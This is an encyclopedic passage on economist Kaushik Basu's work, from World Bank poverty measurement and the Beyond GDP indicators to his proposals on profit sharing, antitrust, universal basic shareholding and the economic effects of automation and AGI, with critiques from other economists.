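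In October 2015 the Bank raised the line for extreme poverty from $1.25 a day to $1.90. The new line mostly restated the old standard in newer prices. Bank economists took the national poverty lines of 15 very poor countries, updated them for inflation, and converted them to dollars using newer data on what money buys in each country. The worldwide count for 2011 stayed close to a billion people. Using the new line, the Bank projected that 702 million people, or 9.6 percent of the world, would be extremely poor in 2015, down from 902 million in 2012.

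Basu also brought in a commission led by the British economist Anthony Atkinson to review how the Bank measured poverty. In 2016 the commission recommended updating the poverty line only for inflation in each country until 2030, and publishing non-income measures of deprivation alongside it. The Bank has since revised the line anyway, most recently to $3.00 a day in 2025.

The World Development Report for 2015, *Mind, Society, and Behavior*, drew on psychology to explain why people, rich or poor, often don't make decisions the way economic models assume. One of its examples was a study of Indian sugarcane farmers, who did better on reasoning tests after the harvest, when they had money, than before it. Another was a test of the Bank's own staff, who read a table of numbers less accurately when it was about the minimum wage, on which many had views, than when the same numbers were about a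 skin cream.

The 2016 report, *Digital Dividends*, was about the internet and other digital technology, which had spread faster than its benefits. Nearly 60 percent of the world's people were still offline. The Bank's economists estimated that, from a purely technical standpoint, machines could take over about two-thirds of jobs in developing countries, including 69 percent in India and 77 percent in China. They expected low wages and slow adoption to delay this, since a firm has little reason to buy a machine that costs more than the workers it replaces.

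These figures reflect what people expected at the time, because they rest on a 2013 study in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over some 700 American occupations. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work would be hard to automate and rated software developers among the safer occupations, years before AI systems could write essays and programs. The figures also rest on the assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, though farming in Ethiopia has little in common with farming in Iowa. Basu wrote a column on technology and inequality the month the report came out.

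### What theory was good for

In *An Economist in the Real World*, Basu finds theory most useful for narrow questions of design, such as how to auction grain. He is more modest about inflation, which he thinks economists can influence without fully understanding. He also couldn't use theory to work out what was politically possible or how the public would take an idea. In a talk in Washington in April 2012, he mentioned a crisis looming in 2014. Indian newspapers reported that he expected no major reforms before the 2014 election, and he had to explain that he had meant a debt crisis in Europe. An adviser can't try out ideas in public as freely as a professor can, because people take an adviser's remarks for government policy. *Policymaker's Journal* (2021), based on the diaries he kept in Delhi and Washington, shows how much of both jobs consisted of meetings, travel and persuasion.

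Basu was also wary of relying on experiments alone. A trial can show that a program worked in one place at one time, but someone still has to judge whether it will work elsewhere. He calls this kind of judgment "reasoned intuition".

### Beyond GDP

Basu and the economist Nora Lustig co-chair the United Nations High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which works on measures beyond gross domestic product (GDP). The 14-member group presented an interim report in November 2025 and its final report in May 2026. The group's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31 indicators, close to half of them from the UN's existing development goals. They include healthy life expectancy, the homicide rate, time spent on unpaid housework and care, loneliness, and the share of wealth that the richest 1 percent own. A practical weakness is that figures for several of the indicators arrive two to four years late,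 while countries publish GDP every quarter.

The group used artificial intelligence as an example of what GDP can miss. AI might bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time, and GDP would reflect the growth but not show who had lost their livelihood.

A list of 31 numbers can't show whether a country is better off overall when some improve and others get worse. The members discussed combining them into a headline figure but could not agree on one. One option was to adjust household income for inequality, for example with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. Suppose the adjustment multiplies average income by (1 − Gini)/(1 − 0.35), where 0.35 is the benchmark Gini. A country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.45 would then score about $16,900, and one with $18,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would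 score about $19,400. A different formula could reverse that ranking.

Basu had met a version of this problem in Sen's lectures. Ranking three countries by three indicators can produce the same cycle as the three voters' rankings of A, B and C. Giving each indicator a numerical score and a weight removes the cycle, but somebody has to choose the weights.

Governments are now discussing the proposals in consultations meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. According to the United Nations (2026), countries and other contributors are as divided as the experts were, with some wanting no headline number, some a few, and others a single index.

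## From labor markets to automation and AI

In January 2016, the month the World Bank published *Digital Dividends*, Basu also wrote a column for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers worldwide. *Is technology making inequality worse?* traced the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, and some of the world's political conflicts, to two kinds of technology. He has kept writing about both. Over the following decade he became less confident that poorer countries would benefit, and he proposed more radical remedies.

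### Saving labor and linking it

Labor-saving technology lets a firm produce the same output with fewer workers. It is as old as stone tools, but Basu thought it was now advancing faster. Sales of industrial robots, for example, rose 27 percent in 2014, to 225,000. He used the term "labor-linking technology" for digital technology that lets people work for employers in other countries without migrating. A bank in Chicago can hire people in Manila to answer its phones and people in Bangalore to write its software.

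Workers in rich countries face both at once, and Basu thought this was why the labor share was falling. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. He gave these figures:

| | 1975 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61% | 57% |
| Australia | 66% | 54% |
| Canada | 61% | 55% |
| Japan | 77% | 60% |
| Turkey | 43% | 34% |

Workers in poorer countries can lose jobs to machines too, but they also gain work from abroad because they cost less. Basu therefore expected emerging economies to do well in the medium term if they could offer employers basic infrastructure and security. He pointed to India's information technology industry, which had lifted the whole economy's growth since the 1990s. He also noted that emerging economies' share of the Fortune 500 had risen from 5 percent in 1990 to 26 percent. That is weaker evidence,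 since companies can grow large for many reasons, and one of his examples was Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company.

Some politicians in rich countries wanted to block outsourcing. Basu thought this would backfire, because firms that had to hire expensive workers at home would lose customers to foreign firms that hired cheaper ones. He later compared such a policy to discovering a vital input in a faraway country and then vowing not to use it. But this argument is about a country's firms, and it offers little to workers whose jobs have already gone abroad.

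Basu wrote that the strain would eventually spread to every country, and that the challenge would be to keep all the growth from going to the owners of machines and shares. He compared this to the Industrial Revolution. In 1741 John Wyatt promoted a spinning machine by saying it would let factory owners replace 30 adults with "ten infirm people or children." Britain later limited child labor and working hours through the Factory Acts, and its economy kept growing. Basu wanted reform on that scale again, starting with education, skills and health care.

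### Profit sharing and the labor share

He also suggested profit sharing, an arrangement that gives workers a claim on profits as well as wages. Suppose a firm pays 60 in wages and makes a profit of 40. It then installs a machine, after which it pays 50 in wages and makes a profit of 70. The workers' total income depends on how much of the profit is theirs:

| Workers' part of the profit | Income before the machine | Income after |
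| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 50 |
| 10% | 64 | 57 |
| 40% | 76 | 78 |

Basu wrote that workers with a stake in their company would have no reason to fear new technology, because their income as owners would make up for the lost wages. In this example, it would do so only if they received at least a third of the profit (the wage loss of 10 divided by the profit gain of 30). A stake in one firm also doesn't help people who have to give it up when they lose their jobs. Economists such as Martin Weitzman had written about the idea before Basu, who acknowledged that it still needed a lot of research.

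A falling labor share need not mean falling wages, however. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than lower them. (B. N. Kausik and Kaushik Basu are different people.) The average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour of work. If an hour of work produces $100 and workers get 60 percent, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $120 an hour and cuts their share to 55 percent, they earn $66.

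In Autor and Kausik's model, wages are highest at a labor share that depends only on the amount of capital, such as machinery, per hour of labor. They estimated that the actual share was above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so further automation should raise average wages in all twelve. For the United States, they estimated that a 1 percent fall in the labor share, say from 60 to 59.4 percent, raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent. They attributed 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, so the decline was less widespread than Basu's column suggested.

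This is a good reason not to use the labor share to measure how well workers are doing. It is a weaker answer to Basu's worry about AI, because an average hourly wage leaves out people who have no work, and the data end in 2021 at the latest. Autor and Kausik also warn that a falling labor share could bring political trouble if workers don't own much of the capital. Their result assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too if the labor share falls because firms have gained market power. Basu had argued in 2019 that digital technology was undermining both assumptions.

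### Monopoly and ownership

The usual remedy for a monopoly is antitrust law, which the United States introduced in 1890 to keep firms competing. In *New Technology and Increasing Returns*, Basu (2019) argued that this remedy was becoming less useful because digital technology brings increasing returns to scale. The more a firm produces, the less each unit costs, and breaking up the firm loses that advantage. A hundred small search engines, for example, would lose the convenience of having one place to search.

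Digital links also let firms in different countries each specialize in one part of a product. One firm makes all the gears for a car, another all the wheels. Basu calls this a vertically serrated industry. It can have many firms without having much competition. Suppose a car costs 20 to make, and buyers want 100 cars minus one for every 1 added to the price. With many firms making whole cars, competition would push the price toward 20, and they would sell 80 cars. Basu's model gives very different results when each firm makes one part and sets its own price:

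| | Price of a car | Cars sold | Firms' combined profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm makes the whole car | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Three firms make one part each | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Seven firms make one part each | 90 | 10 | 700 |

A firm that adds a dollar to the price of its part makes the whole car a dollar more expensive. It keeps that dollar on every car sold, but all the firms lose sales. So each charges more than is good for the group, much as players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and both the firms and the buyers end up worse off than with a single monopoly. Specializing should also make the parts cheaper to produce, but here the buyers would still be worse off. Even if cars cost nothing to make, three firms would together charge 75 for one.

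Basu did not think prices would always climb like this. A retailer who assembles the parts might bring the price back down to 60 by controlling how many cars are sold. Or a retailer with enough data might charge each customer the most they would pay. The retailer would then sell 80 cars, as many as under full competition, but the buyers would gain nothing. Economists call this outcome efficient because nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Basu argued that slavery was probably efficient in the same sense, so efficiency can't be the only aim of antitrust law.

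He still wanted American regulators to enforce the existing law more firmly. But he proposed leaving many large firms intact and spreading their ownership: "A monopoly of production must not mean a monopoly of income." Laws would require each company to have many small shareholders. Someone could still get very rich from small stakes in hundreds of companies, so everyone, employed or not, would also have a right to a fraction of the nation's profits. A worker who lost her job to a robot would keep that right, whereas she might lose her share under profit sharing in a single firm.

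Basu called these "fledgling ideas" and pointed out ways around them. Executives might take profits as salary. Rich people might trade favors instead of money, as if Picasso had painted for Stravinsky and Stravinsky had composed for Picasso. Spreading ownership might also weaken innovation. One critic he cites, Shroff, argued that the main problem in India was the close relationship between business and the state. (Basu added the question mark to his subtitle, *The End of the Antitrust Century?*, after comments from Joseph Stiglitz.)

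In a column that November, *How to tame Big Tech*, Basu compared a dominant digital platform to a central bank. He argued that if the whole economy depends on an organization, a few people should not run it for their own gain.

### How long poorer countries have

Basu returned to labor-linking technology in his chapter of *An Inclusive Future?* (2022), a Brookings Institution report by Autor, Basu and colleagues. He expected outsourcing to grow because the pandemic had taught people to work at a distance. But he now put a rough date on the end of poorer countries' advantage, suggesting that they might not feel the falling demand for traditional labor for another five or even ten years, until some time between 2027 and 2032.

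Basu has since become less hopeful about India. In 2016 its information technology industry was one of his success stories, but in Shanghai in October 2026 he used the country as a warning, Li Yuwen (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. He said India had risen on information technology services, but AI was now changing that work and youth unemployment was getting worse. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would take away poor countries' main way of catching up, which is to import capital and know-how that make their underused workers more productive.

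In the 2022 chapter, Basu was optimistic about total output. He used estimates that the world economy grew 0.32 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution and 3.17 percent a year between 1973 and 2003. He suggested that a similar jump could take growth to about 25 percent a year, doubling the economy roughly every three years. This extrapolates from a single precedent, and Basu warned against doing so mechanically, but he thought people before the Industrial Revolution would have found 2 percent growth just as absurd. He added that much of the growth could take the form of better health, art and leisure, which need not destroy the environment.

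To prepare for this, he wanted schools to train people for creative work, including music, mathematics and scientific research. He also renewed his proposal to give everyone a share of the nation's profits, now calling it "universal basic shareholding." He wrote that a tax on profits could pay for similar transfers and might be easier to introduce, but that workers' morale might be better if they were owners.

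If one country did this alone, rich people might move their money elsewhere. Basu therefore called for a minimal global constitution that would include transfers from rich to poor across borders. There is no world government to enforce one, but he considered this less of an obstacle than it seems because, as he had argued in *The Republic of Beliefs*, national laws have no outside enforcer either.

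### Keynes and the accordion tax

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would live four to eight times as well and work perhaps three hours a day. Basu (2024) revisited the prediction in *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, as AI threatened to displace millions of workers. He judged that Keynes was right about living standards but wrong about work. Keynes had expected people to stop striving once they were comfortable. He underestimated greed and the desire to stay ahead of others, which Basu thinks keeps the rich working harder than ever.

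Basu proposed what he calls an accordion tax, which takes money from people with above-average incomes and gives it to those below the average, without changing anyone's rank. A simple version would halve everyone's distance from the average. If four people earn 10, 20, 30 and 340, the average is 100, and their incomes would become 55, 60, 65 and 220. Basu argued that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos would keep innovating under this tax, because they care mainly about where they rank among the richest.

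Most people don't work for a place on a list, though some billionaires may. In this version everyone, including the person who earns 10, keeps only about half of any extra income. The result is the same as taxing all income at 50 percent and dividing the proceeds equally, so economists' usual worries about high tax rates apply. An income tax may also miss much of a billionaire's fortune if it comes from unsold shares that have risen in value.

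### Artificial general intelligence

In June 2026 Basu (2026) wrote a column on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems that can perform any human cognitive task. He suggested that AGI might be a case of the knowledge curse. He also praised a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for recognizing "massive risks" as well as benefits.

If machines outperform people in virtually every domain, Basu wrote, labor could become obsolete. He meant paid labor; people would still find things to do and might enjoy far more leisure. Workers who are worse than machines can still be employable, because machines may be too scarce or expensive to do everything. But if a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, a person can't charge much more. Retraining people for creative work, which Basu had recommended in 2022, would not help much if machines were better at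 that too.

Most adults live on what they earn, so billions could lose their livelihoods. Altman proposes a universal basic income, a regular payment that guarantees every person a minimum income. According to BIEN, a network that follows basic income policy, Basu had earlier recommended "some form of basic income" for the United States as a better response to workers' insecurity than trade barriers. He now thought a basic income might not be enough.

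He was now also worried about power. If a few people controlled AGI, he wrote, they could have unprecedented power over everyone else, and a basic income would not take that power away. Giving everyone access to AGI would also be only part of the solution, because extreme concentrations of wealth could still push democracies into authoritarianism. Even today's millionaires might end up in the underclass. He concluded that the world may need a universal basic share, which would limit how much of the world's wealth any one person or small group could hold.

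This conclusion doesn't require all paid work to disappear. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that even if many well-paid jobs remain, a much larger share of income going to capital would tend to increase inequality greatly. The link between wealth and power is harder to assess. Shares with extra votes can let a founder control a company while owning a small part of it, so a limit on wealth might leave control of AGI unchanged. A government that owned the most powerful systems could also threaten democracy even if no official was rich.

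Basu did not say what the limit should be, what counts as a small group, who would measure people's wealth, who would enforce the limit, or where the excess would go. The size of the limit matters because if each person could hold up to one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth, ten thousand people could still own all of it.

The name is also confusing, because Ray and Moene had already used it for something else in *The universal basic share and social incentives* (2016). In their proposal, a country commits a fixed fraction of its national income to equal payments for everyone, so the payments double if the country's income doubles. Unlike a limit on the richest, this guarantees something to the poorest. Basu had cited their work in 2022 when he proposed universal basic shareholding.

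In *How to stop the AI-pocalypse* (late September 2026), Basu noted that anxiety about AI had taken "an existential turn," with the industry's own leaders warning that the technology could end humanity.

### Shanghai

In October, Basu was in Shanghai for the Bund Summit, a finance conference, and told reporters that no one could stop the advance of technology and that embracing AI was the right choice. He thought China was well placed because it produced so many patents and was investing heavily in universities. But he warned that an economy could grow while nearly all the income went to very few people and many others had almost nothing to do.

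Basu did not think any country could solve this alone, partly because capital can cross borders and weaken national redistribution. Each government has a reason to tax capital a little less than its neighbors, even if all would prefer higher taxes everywhere. Trammell expects a steep global tax on capital to be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous. Basu suggested that the United States and China move first and bring other countries along. If they agreed, other countries would have less reason to fear losing investment to them, though a small country could still gain by staying out.

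During the conference Basu also recorded a television interview, which Dragon TV broadcast on November 25. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news company, he said that productivity would rise but the gains would go to people who owned shares and intellectual property, while those who used to work would suddenly have nothing. He thought the outcome depended on whether people could create new rules in time. Yicai's newspaper reported that he called for reforms to spread shareholdings more widely, which is closer to his 2019 proposal than to the limit on wealth he had suggested in June.
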